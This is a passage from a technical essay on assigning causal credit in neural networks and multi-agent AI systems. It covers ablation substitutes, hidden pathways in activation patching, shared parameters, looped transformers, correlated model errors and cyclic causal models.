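But those suppositions describe possible faults. A good thrower sometimes misses, and a checker can time out. No fault in the tester, however, would let it patch a program that was never written. The equations give a value for Y in that case only because they don't represent what the tester depends on.

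In a real system, we can test the equation T = K by giving the tester an empty file. If the tester returns nothing, the equation is correct and the state we stipulated never arises. But a tester that is a language model might read the task description and write the program itself. In that case the equation is wrong, because T would be 1 whatever the coder did. The tester would then be an alternative to the coder, as the lightning is to the match, and a degree of responsibility of ½ would be justified. If T = K does hold, stipulating that state gives the tester credit that only a more capable tester would deserve.

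In a neural network, the researcher can compute the output for any activations, which seems to strengthen the reply from the equations. But training shaped each component only on activations that the rest of the network produced. Given a combination that never arose in training, a component's output may have little to do with its usual role. In that case, the computed contribution is well defined but doesn't measure what the component ordinarily contributes.

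### Removing arrows that have become impossible

In *The metaphysics of causal models*, Handfield, Twardy and colleagues propose that every arrow in a causal model must correspond to a physical process that could connect the two variables, such as the flight of a rock. If something elsewhere in the actual run makes that process impossible, they call the arrow wounded and remove it before asking what caused what.

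The simplest model of the broken bottle has one variable for each throw and one for the shattering. Suzy's rock has already broken the bottle, so no process can connect Billy's throw to the shattering. Once we remove the arrow from Billy's throw to the shattering, his throw can't be a cause, and we don't have to imagine his rock missing the bottle.

Handfield and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is incomplete. The old equation for the shattering includes Billy's throw, and they give no general method for writing a new one. Fixing the shattering at its actual value instead would deny Suzy credit as well.

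As written, their rule also doesn't cover the tester. It excludes cases in which the variable that blocks an arrow is an ancestor of the component where the arrow starts, and the coder is a direct cause of the tester. The rule also depends on what actually happened, and in the actual run the tester had a program to patch. We could extend it to imagined situations by removing the arrow from T to Y whenever we suppose that K = 0, because no patched copy could reach the user. Y would then equal K, and the tester would get no credit. The extended rule would still let us hold the checker idle in our earlier example, since a bad draft can reach the user when nobody checks it.

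Inside a neural network, checking whether a state is physically possible would not help much, because a researcher can write any numbers into any activation and later layers will process them. We need to know whether the network would ever produce that state by itself.

### What to put in a component's place

The measured importance of a component depends heavily on what an ablation substitutes for its output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a substitute can harm the network's answer. Deletion removes information about the input, and only this harm reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives conflicting signals unlike anything in its training.

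Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when the component's output is always a

The loss measures how far the damaged network's predictions are from the intact network's, and Li and Janson find a\* by gradient descent. Because a\* is a constant, it carries no information about the input, so the component's information is completely deleted. They prove that no other substitute chosen independently of the input can give a lower average loss. If zero ablation gives a higher loss than a\*, the excess must come from spoofing.

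The comparison used GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One measure was the harm from optimal ablation divided by the harm from another method, taken as the median across heads and MLPs. The other was how closely each method's ranking of the components matched the ranking from a more careful substitution, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

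| Substitute | Harm from optimal ablation as a share of this method's harm | Rank correlation with the matched substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, therefore, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. This choice also affects which components look important, since a rank correlation of 0.590 allows large changes in the order.

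A resampled output is one that the component really produces, but it carries information about another prompt, such as the wrong names, which can conflict with what the other components supply. An average is less specific and probably conflicts with them less, which would explain why resampling did more harm than the mean. Li and Janson don't claim that optimal ablation removes spoofing altogether. Any value may convey something to the network, and the best constant may itself be one that the component never produces.

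Zero ablation can also make an explanation include more components than it needs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes an attempt to cut a model down to the components needed for one task. The reduced model needed more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The suggested reason is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter.

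### When natural values make an unnatural combination

Holding components at their actual values does not guarantee a realistic state either. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a simple geometric case. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (r, r). This point is √2 × r from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge of the disc. Some combination of natural values will fall outside the natural region unless that region is a box with its sides parallel to the axes. Path patching can therefore produce an unrealistic state whenever it combines a changed output with frozen ones.

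They also examined three common methods in practice. The first adds the average difference between two classes to an activation. The second rebuilds an activation from a list of learned features. The third, distributed alignment search, trains a transformation of the activations to find a part that researchers can swap between runs to change the answer as predicted. All three produced activations further from natural activations than natural variation would explain.

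Such a departure is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on later layers. It is more serious if it activates what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that stays inactive on natural inputs but affects the answer under intervention. They built a small network with three units whose outputs add up to a score. A positive score means class A and zero means class B. To turn a B into an A, they added the difference between the average A input and the average B input.

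| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention succeeds both times, but for the first B the whole score comes from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input of either class. Averages can also be unnatural. The point midway between the two natural A inputs scores zero, so this network would not classify it as an A.

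A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example with a third class, C, a context signal normally had to exceed at least 1.25 to make the network choose C. After the intervention, a signal of 0.75 was enough. A researcher who tested the intervention only with weak context signals would have concluded that it only turned B into A.

If an engineer wants to know whether changing an activation can control a model, it may be acceptable for the change to work through an unnatural, hidden pathway. But success through such a pathway is no evidence that the model itself uses that activation to reach its answer.

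### Misleading directions

According to Grant and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that searching for the direction in which a network encodes a fact can go wrong in this way. This illusion requires one direction that varies with the fact but doesn't affect the answer, and another that could affect the answer but never varies.

We call these directions a and b. The network does not use a, and b never changes on natural inputs. Suppose that a is 0 in the run we want to change and 2 in the run that supplies the replacement, while b is 0 in both. The search may settle on the diagonal halfway between a and b. Copying the position along this diagonal from the second run into the first sets both a and b to 1. The answer changes because b has changed, so the diagonal wrongly appears to encode the fact.

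Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed how often this happens in practice. The frequency is hard to measure because nobody knows which successful interventions in an ordinary network used the wrong route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) addressed this by planting hidden pathways in four language models, ranging from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. They set the pathways to stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change. After a successful intervention, they could switch the pathways off and check whether the intervention still worked.

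They used two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". When they ran distributed alignment search on the altered models, it tended to find the planted pathways. The search optimises for changing the answer, and this objective does not favour the route that the network normally uses. On the pronoun task, the three kinds of planted pathway that were easiest to detect supplied most of the model's preference for the chosen answer in 81 to 100% of successes. On the verb task, where the natural signal was stronger, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

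Rejecting interventions that move an activation far from its natural values would be a poor safeguard on the pronoun task that Liu and Chen tested. They used the distance to the nearest natural activation to detect successes through a planted pathway, and it scored 0.21 to 0.46, where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. Those successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did, perhaps because the pathway let a small shift in the activation change the decision.

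Their own test repeats the intervention while forcing each later neuron to stay within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer mostly disappears, the intervention's success probably depended on unnatural activity. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that first moves each layer's activity towards nearby natural states often did better, but scored only 0.48 on pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

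In unaltered models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard methods, including ordinary patching and distributed alignment search, relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. This makes it unlikely that out-of-range activity explains most published patching results on tasks like these. But the same test detected at most 2.6% of the successes that used planted pathways with unnatural combinations, so we can't use it to conclude that such combinations are rare. The experiments also let later layers respond to each change, so they don't measure how often methods that freeze other components, such as path patching, produce misleading results.

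The one exception among the unaltered models was Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task, when Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction that ordinary alignment search had found and from the main direction of natural variation. In that test, 49 of the search's 154 successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. Liu and Chen describe these 49 only as candidates for a wrong mechanism, because forcing neurons back into range can make later layers compensate, which may exaggerate the dependence.

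### Keeping interventions realistic

Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a term to the training of the search that pulls each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended combination of values. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone reduced the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of the term to the usual training also reduced the distance without loss of accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and the results with planted pathways support this.

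Liu and Chen instead penalise the search when it causes unnatural activity in later layers. They tried this only on GPT-2. For the more detectable kinds of pathway on the pronoun task, the penalty reduced the share of successes that relied on planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. The success rate also fell, from 94–98% to 87–89%, which is a small loss if the aim is to find the mechanism the model uses.

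The penalty worked much less well when the search could not use the directions that carry the genuine signal. With one kind of pathway, the success rate dropped from 66% to 17%, and every remaining success ran mainly through the planted pathway. With the other two kinds, at least 92% of successes did. A penalty can steer the search towards the natural mechanism only if the search is able to use that mechanism.

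## What happens when components share parameters?

Many AI systems use the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, in more than one place. This creates another kind of impossible state. Two components may produce separate outputs, but we can't change how one works without changing the other.

### Modularity

Modularity is the assumption that we can change one component's mechanism without changing any other's. Interventions rely on it because they replace one equation and leave the rest unchanged. Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, uses the example of a block sliding down a slope. If we grease the slope, friction follows a new rule but gravity doesn't, so we can predict how the block will move by combining the new rule for friction with the old one for gravity. If every change to one part's rule also changed another's, Woodward would take this as a sign that we had divided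 the mechanism into the wrong parts.

Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, use modularity to defend a general principle about causes, the causal Markov condition. It holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, we can learn nothing more about it from other variables that it doesn't affect. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings a storm. Once we know the pressure, reading the barometer doesn't help us predict the storm, and moving its needle by hand won't change the weather. Hausman and Woodward argue that anyone who gives up this condition must also give up the view that we can use causes to manipulate their effects.

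Cartwright (2001) replies in *Modularity* that many ordinary machines aren't modular. When the toast is done, a lever in the toaster moves forward, which breaks the circuit and pushes the rack open. Bolts join the rack to the lever, so nothing can move the rack alone while the toaster works as designed. By Cartwright's account, Hausman answers that two effects rarely share their *complete* cause, which includes every helping condition. The bolts, for instance, help cause the rack's movement but not the break in the circuit. Cartwright objects that the bolts are part of the toaster's design, not a cause that operates within it. She adds that if all causal systems were modular, nobody could build a bomb that was impossible to defuse.

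Hausman and Woodward later restated their argument, but Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still considers the proof invalid. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) also finds that the proof is invalid, but that a reformulated version of modularity would repair it. We can analyse a neural network without settling whether all causal systems are modular, because we can look up which of its components share parameters.

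Another of Cartwright's examples is closer to a neural network. In a carburettor, the shape of one chamber helps to determine several flows at once, so an engineer who reshapes it to change one flow will change the others too. Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, answers that an intervention overrules an equation and leaves its parameters alone. Two falling objects have the accelerations

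a₁ = g

a₂ = g

We can't change gravity for only one of the two falling objects, but we can catch the first, which sets its acceleration a₁ to 0 and leaves the second's acceleration a₂ at g. Similarly, a flow regulator could fix one flow in the carburettor without a new chamber.

Pearl's answer works for activations in a neural network, since we can overwrite one activation and still compute the others from their equations. It doesn't work for a shared weight (a parameter that multiplies a signal), because the weight has the same value wherever the network uses it.

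### One weight used twice

The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by the same weight twice:

y = w · w · x

Let x = 1 and w = 3, so that y = 9. We compare this with a baseline of w = 1, which leaves the signal unchanged. The table shows what happens if we pretend we can set the weight separately for each of its two uses.

| First use | Second use | y | Drop from 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
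| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Resetting either use alone lowers the output by 6, for a sum of 12, but resetting the weight itself, which changes both uses, lowers it by only 8. The difference is the interaction, 9 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 4, which arises because each use contributes more when the other is also at 3.

The Shapley value removes the discrepancy. Starting from the baseline, the first use to change raises y from 1 to 3, and the second raises it from 3 to 9. Averaging over the two orders gives each use a credit of (2 + 6)/2 = 4, and the credits add up to 8. But this calculation depends on the two middle rows of the table, where the weight is 3 in one place and 1 in the other. The network stores a single number for both uses, so training or editing it could never produce that state. We could build a copy with two separate weights, but that would be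 a different network.

We can get the same values of y by skipping one of the multiplications and passing the signal through unchanged. This is a legitimate intervention because it changes an output, as catching one of Pearl's falling objects does. A credit of 4 is therefore a reasonable share for each *multiplication* in this run. It is not the effect of setting the weight to 1 in only one place, which is impossible because the multiplications share the weight.

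### Why gradients add up

The gradient is the rate at which y changes as we change the weight. If we could nudge only the first use, y would change at a rate of 3, because the second use multiplies the nudge by 3. The same is true of the second use. Nudging the weight itself changes y at a rate of 2wx = 6, so the gradient splits without a remainder:

3 + 3 = 6

Training depends on calculating a contribution for each use of a shared weight. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, calculates these contributions and adds them up.

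The split is exact only in the limit of very small changes. If we lower the weight by d, then

sum of the separate drops = 6d

actual drop = 9 − (3 − d)² = 6d − d²

| Reduction in w | Sum of separate drops | Actual drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.0599 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

The difference shrinks with the square of the change, so it hardly matters when a training method takes small steps, but it matters a great deal when we remove a component entirely.

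We can divide a large change exactly if we move the weight gradually from 1 to 3 and split each small gain by the gradient. When the weight is at w, each use contributes at a rate of w, so its total is

∫₁³ w dw = (9 − 1)/2 = 4

The weight has the same value in both places throughout the change. The result equals the Shapley value here because the two uses are interchangeable. If the first use squared the weight, so that y = w² · w · x, the Shapley value would give 16 to the first use and 10 to the second, while the gradual method would give about 17.3 and 8.7. Both pairs add up to the actual change of 26, so we can't use efficiency to choose between them.

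### Tied embeddings and looped layers

Many language models, including GPT-2, use one table of numbers both to represent input tokens and to score tokens as possible answers, which is called tying the embeddings. If we overwrite the vector for "Mary" at one position in a sentence, we change only the input at that position. If we instead edit the row for "Mary" in the table, we also change the score of "Mary" as an answer. If the model then gives a wrong answer, we can't tell from that answer alone whether the changed input or the changed scoring caused it.

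Even without tied embeddings, a transformer shares parameters across positions, because it applies each attention head's weights at every position in the text. Credit to a head can therefore mean credit for what the head did at one position or at all of them.

Looped transformers take sharing much further by passing the signal through the same block of layers several times. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces the approach to models from 2019 and 2020, and researchers have since tried it in larger language models. Suppose that a model has p layers before the loop, k layers in it and l after it, and that it runs the loop d times. As *LoopCD* (2026) sets out,

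layers stored = p + k + l

layers computed = p + kd + l

The looped model Huginn has 2 layers before its loop, 4 in it and 2 after it. The loop runs 32 times, so the model stores 8 layers but computes 132. If we silence one looped layer's output on the tenth pass, we measure the effect of one of that layer's 32 uses. Erasing the layer's weights removes all 32 uses at once, and there is no reason to expect the resulting effect to equal the sum of the 32 separate effects.

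Whether a looped layer should be credited as a single component depends partly on whether it does the same job on each pass. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts each use as a "virtual layer", so two layers repeated eight times make 16. It finds that each loop goes through a series of stages similar to those a comparable ordinary model spreads over its whole depth. This suggests that a stored layer has a fairly stable job, so it makes sense to speak of what its weights contribute.

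A shared block can play the same role on every pass but matter more on some passes than on others. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) measured how much the later layers matter to a model's output. In standard transformers they contribute less than earlier layers, but looped models depend on them more. Attention's contribution also rose and fell in a four-layer cycle, the same length as the looped block.

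*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) estimates how much a model gains from running the same block repeatedly. A model with 410 million parameters that runs its block four times performs about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. Reusing the weights therefore improves performance, but much less than having separate weights for each pass. Because the comparison is between separately trained models, it doesn't measure how much a particular pass contributes to a finished model. A model trained to use four passes may do much worse with three than a model trained with three.

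### Agents that share a policy

Researchers who train several agents together often use one network for all of them, as in COMA. In our earlier archive example, the team gets 10 if both agents are thorough, 2 if only A is, 6 if only B is, and 0 if both skim. Suppose again that each is thorough half the time.

With separate policies, raising A's probability of being thorough increases the average reward at a rate of 3, and raising B's increases it at a rate of 7. With a shared policy, and nothing in their inputs to tell the agents apart, both have the same probability p. The average reward is then

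2p² + 8p

When each agent is thorough with probability p = ½, the gradient of the average reward with respect to p is 10, the sum of 3 from A and 7 from B. A small update to the shared network can therefore add the agents' separate signals without error. But if p jumps from ½ to 1, the average reward rises by 5.5. Making only A thorough adds 1.5 and making only B thorough adds 3.5, for a total of 5. The other 0.5 comes from both being thorough together.

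COMA's baseline can still hold the other agents' actions fixed when the agents share weights, but any update prompted by A's signal also changes B's policy. Sharing weights also causes trouble when agents with the same input need to do different things. A shared policy that always gives the same response to an input can't send A to one half of the archive and B to the other. Designers commonly add each agent's identity to its input so that the same weights can produce different behaviour.

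### Several agents run from one model

In a team of language-model agents, the writer and the checker are often the same model with different instructions. We can still replace one draft and rerun the checker. But if the writer gets a question wrong because of a weakness in the model, the checker may share it.

Suppose the writer gets 20 out of 100 questions wrong, and the checker would also get 20 wrong answering alone. If their errors are independent, both fail on about 4 questions, so the checker can repair the writer's other 16 errors. If both fail on the same 20, it can't repair any. The checker's contribution therefore depends on how much its errors overlap with the writer's, even if its own accuracy stays the same.

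Different language models already share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models, drawn from hundreds, gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The rate was 97% for two Meta models, one apparently built on the other, and 99.87% for two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, so replacing two weak agents with two strong ones may reduce errors without making the remaining ones more independent.

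*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found similar results earlier for 37 models. All 37 failed the same 160 questions on a large test with ten options per question. If the models had guessed at random among the wrong options, about 23% would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question. Some of this agreement could come from questions whose official answer is wrong.

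*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the poor result of voting to correlated errors. Including weaker models in the vote could by itself pull the result below the best model's score, so the agreement on wrong options is more direct evidence of correlated errors.

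Agents that run from the same weights probably share even more of their errors, although different instructions and random sampling can make their errors differ. Shared errors don't show that one agent influenced the other. If the checker approves a wrong draft, we can give it the question and document without the draft. If it makes the same mistake, the two agents probably share a weakness, but if it answers correctly, the draft probably misled it.

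### Copies of one program

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program receive the same input. If we intercept the first copy's output and replace it, the second copy's output won't change. But if the program itself had given a different answer, both outputs would have changed.

The outputs, like a barometer reading and a storm, have a common cause, which here is the program. Cartwright considers a case in which one cause fully determines two effects and nothing else can vary either of them. If we imagine the first effect being different because the cause was different, the second would be different too. She accepts this reading of the counterfactual as reasonable for some purposes, but not for finding out whether the first effect causes the second.

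Jäger argues in *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation* that a similar mistake affects whole theories of causation. In one example, a law of nature makes the two halves of a world mirror images of each other. If a woman in one half had not clapped, her mirror image would not have clapped either. Yet her clap doesn't cause her mirror image's clap, which already has a full explanation in its own half.

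Some people doubt that such a world is possible, so Jäger also uses a law from physics. Under Gauss's law, the electric flux through any closed surface (roughly, the net field pointing outwards) is proportional to the charge inside. If a lone proton had been absent at some moment, the flux through a very large sphere around its location would have been zero soon afterwards, before any signal from the proton could have reached the sphere. Jäger concludes that dependence without causation is possible, and that leading accounts based on structural equations, including Hitchcock's and Halpern's, give the wrong result in such cases.

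Copies of a program depend on each other because they share code, not because of a law of nature. An analyst who takes for granted that the code is the same could conclude that the second copy's output depends on the first's, draw an arrow from the first output to the second in a causal diagram, and credit the first copy with the second copy's work. Adding a variable for the code, with an arrow to each output, prevents this mistake.

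Decision theorists disagree about which supposition a copy should use when it chooses. Suppose two copies can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, a copy treats the other's choice as fixed because its own choice doesn't affect it. Defecting then earns 1 more whatever the other copy does, so both defect and get 1. Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, a copy considers what the program they share should output. If the program outputs "cooperate", both copies cooperate and get 2.

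The case for functional decision theory is that copies which follow it do better. Critics reply that a copy cannot affect a choice that another computer makes independently, and that it's unclear what it means to imagine a fixed program giving an output it doesn't give. A defender can answer that the program doesn't know its output while it is deciding. The dispute concerns a copy that is already running. Someone choosing which program to install on both computers can use causal decision theory and still count the effects on both, since the installation causes both choices.

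We can find what one copy contributed to a finished run by replacing only that copy's output. This would be true even if functional decision theory succeeded as a guide to choice. To find what the program contributed, we have to change both copies' outputs.

### Credit to a run, a role or the weights

When several agents use one model, we need to say whether credit goes to a run, a role or the weights. A run is one use of the model to produce an output. A role is a position in the system, such as writer or checker, along with its instructions and tools. Every run uses the same weights, whatever its role.

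Suppose the writer misreads a table in 20 of 100 documents, and the checker, which runs on the same model, misreads the same 20. The user then gets 20 wrong answers. The table below shows how many of them we could prevent by using a model that reads every table correctly, or by correcting a single draft.

| Credit for the failures goes to | What we change | Wrong answers prevented |
|---|---|---|
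| One run of the writer | One wrong draft | 1 |
| The writer's role | The model that writes every draft | 20 |
| The checker's role | The model that checks every draft | 20 |
| The shared weights | The model behind both roles | 20 |

The effects of replacing the model in each role add up to 40, because every failure needed both agents to misread the table.

If the writer misreads tables only because its instructions tell it to skip the column headings, the fault lies in those instructions, and the same weights may work well in other roles. If the model misreads tables under any instructions, the fault lies in the weights, and retraining them would help every agent that uses the model. Retraining could also change how those agents behave on tasks they already do well, whereas giving the checker a different model would leave the writer's drafts unchanged.

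## What happens when components feed back into one another?

In the question-answering system, influence runs one way, from the retriever to the writer and then to the checker. In many other systems, later components also influence earlier ones. For example, two agents revise each other's drafts, a recurrent network takes its own previous state as input, and a language model takes as input the words it has just generated. Every component in such a loop is downstream of every other, so changing one while holding the rest fixed overrides effects of the change.

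### A loop of two components

Let x and y be the outputs of two components. Each passes on half of what it receives from the other and adds a contribution of its own, u or v:

x = 0.5y + u

y = 0.5x + v

If u = v = 1, the only values that satisfy both equations are x = y = 2, and the system's output is x + y = 4. To find the credit for u, we set it to 0.

| | x | y | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
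| Actual state | 2 | 2 | 4 | |
| u = 0, both components respond | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | 2 |
| u = 0, y stays at 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The results for v are the same. If both components respond, u and v get 2 each, which adds up to the whole output. If we hold the other component fixed, they get 1 each, which adds up to only half of it.

The missing half is amplification by the loop. A contribution of 1 from u raises x by 1, which raises y by 0.5, which raises x by another 0.25, and so on:

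1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

Holding y fixed keeps only the first term of this series. It also produces a state in which the loop could not settle, because when x is 1, y's equation gives 1.5 instead of 2.

We get different numbers again if we silence a whole component instead of removing only what it adds. If we set x to 0 and let y respond, y falls to 1 and the output falls by 3. Silencing y also lowers the output by 3, so the two losses add up to 6. If we hold the other component fixed, each loss is 2 and they add up to the correct total of 4. But these credits only show which component delivered each part of the output, and half of what x delivered came from y.

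### When the equations have no single solution

With any coefficients a and b in place of the two halves, the loop is

x = ay + u

y = bx + v

and substituting one equation into the other gives

x = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

The product ab is the fraction of a signal that remains after one trip round the loop. If ab = 1, we would have to divide by zero to solve for x and y. Suppose a = b = 1 and u = v = 1. Then x must be 1 more than y, and y must be 1 more than x, which is impossible. If instead u = v = 0, the equations require only that x = y, so any pair of equal numbers is a solution.

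As the product approaches 1, holding the other component fixed misses nearly everything:

| a and b | Loss without u, both respond | Loss without u, y stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 | no answer | 1, if there were an actual state to start from |

In *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) work out when causal models with cycles give definite answers. They call a set of variables uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for every value of the other variables and almost every value of the outside influences. Models without cycles always have this property, but an intervention can remove it from a model with cycles.

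Our two-component loop is safe in this respect, because fixing either component breaks the only cycle. With three components, things can go wrong. Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, give this example, where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are outside influences:

x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

If all three influences are 1, the solution is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and x₃ = −2. Fixing x₃ at 1 leaves no solution, because the first equation requires x₁ = x₂ + 1 and the second requires x₂ = x₁ + 2.

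Holding x₃ at its actual value of −2 doesn't help, because both remaining equations then reduce to x₁ = x₂ + 1, which infinitely many pairs satisfy. In a model without cycles, holding a component at its actual value changes nothing until we change something else, but here it leaves x₁ and x₂ undetermined. If we then set e₁ to 0 to measure its contribution while x₃ stays at −2, the equations contradict each other again, so the direct effect does not exist.

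The reason is that x₃ cancels the influence of x₁ on x₂. Once we fix x₃, the first two components form a loop with a product of 1. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula for linear models:

remaining components = (I − W)⁻¹ × (input from the fixed component + their own contributions)

When part of a linear loop is frozen, the equations for the remaining components have exactly one solution only if I − W has an inverse. Here W is the table of links among those components, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Anyone who freezes part of such a loop should check that this inverse exists.

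Even when there is a unique solution, the system may never reach it. If a = b = 2 and u = v = 1, the only solution is x = y = −1. But if both components start at 0, their outputs grow without limit as they update, going 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. According to the formula, removing u would raise the system's output from −2 to −1, but in the running system it would slow the growth. *backShift* (2015), which presents a method for learning cyclic models from data, describes such unstable solutions as being of little practical interest. It adds that a stable loop can become unstable after an intervention, so an ablation may remove the component that was keeping the rest stable.

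### What a counterfactual means in a loop

Bongers and colleagues define counterfactuals with a twin model, which contains two copies of every equation. Both copies receive the same outside influences. We leave one copy unchanged, intervene on the other and compare them. If the altered copy has no solution, the counterfactual has no answer, and if it has several, the model does not determine which would have occurred.

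They call a model simple if every subset of its variables is uniquely solvable. In a simple model, every intervention that fixes variables has a definite result, and so does every counterfactual, including those that hold some effects of a change at their actual values. Our loop with coefficients of 0.5 is simple, so each of these results exists, but a result that exists doesn't necessarily measure credit sensibly. For example, the state with u = 0 and y = 2 has a definite output of 3, but it leaves out the amplification.

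Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025), in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, give a condition that is easier to check. The model is simple if applying all the equations once shrinks the distance between every pair of states by at least some fixed proportion. Our loop meets this condition because each update at least halves the larger of the differences in x and y.

They also consider milder interventions, which rescale a component's output or add a constant to it but leave its inputs connected. If the scaling factor is between −1 and 1, the altered model still has exactly one solution, so an engineer can safely ask what would happen if a component's output were halved. Larger factors can leave the model with no solution. For example, if we multiply x's output by 4, its equation becomes x = 2y + 4, the product of the coefficients rises from 0.25 to 1, and no values of x and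 y satisfy both equations.

### Unrolling the loop in time

Bongers and colleagues point out that the process behind a cyclic model has no cycles over time. The price of a product affects later demand, which affects a still later price. The cycle appears when we describe only the state in which the process settles, or when we ignore the delays. We can therefore remove it by giving each variable a time stamp:

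x at step t + 1 = 0.5 × (y at step t) + u

y at step t + 1 = 0.5 × (x at step t) + v

This is called unrolling. All arrows now run from earlier steps to later ones, so every intervention has exactly one result. But one component has become many, one for each step, and we have to decide whether to change it at one step or all of them.

Suppose the loop has settled at x = y = 2. We remove u either for one step or permanently, and measure how far the output has fallen after n steps.

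| n | u missing at the first step only | u missing at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 1.998 |

After one step the state is x = 1 and y = 2, the same state we got by holding y fixed. So that state can occur, but it lasts only one step, until y receives the new value of x. Holding the other component fixed gives the effect one step after u is removed, and letting both respond gives the effect after the loop has settled.

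The choice of outcome also matters. Removing u once hardly changes the final state, but the losses summed over every step come to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. This total equals the permanent drop in output from removing u for good.

Unrolling also works when the product of the coefficients is 1. If a = b = 1, u = v = 1 and both components start at 0, the output rises by 2 at each step and never settles. Removing u for one step lowers the output by 1 at every later step. Removing it throughout lowers the output by n after n steps, so the credit for u is defined for any finite horizon but grows without limit as the horizon lengthens.

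However, the equilibrium does not determine how to unroll the feedback over time. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that a system's components can adjust faster or slower without changing where the system settles, so observations of the settled state cannot show how it got there. If y reacted to x within the same step, the loss after the first step would have been 1.5 instead of 1. To assign credit over a short horizon, we need to know how quickly each component responds.

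### Recurrent and equilibrium networks

A recurrent network computes each new internal state from the current input and the previous state. Its steps happen in a known order, so the loop is already unrolled. If we silence a unit at one step, the effect may fade, as in the table, or last until the end of the run if the unit serves as a memory. If we silence the unit at every step, we measure its contribution to the whole run. These two results differ for the same reason that silencing one pass of a looped transformer differs from erasing the weights all its passes share.

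Deep equilibrium models take this to the limit. McCallum, Arora and Foster (2025), in *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models*, describe them as replacing many layers with a single layer that the network applies again and again, and whose output is the point at which further applications change nothing. *Deep equilibrium models as estimators for continuous latent variables* (2022) gives a simple form:

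z = σ(γz + θ × input)

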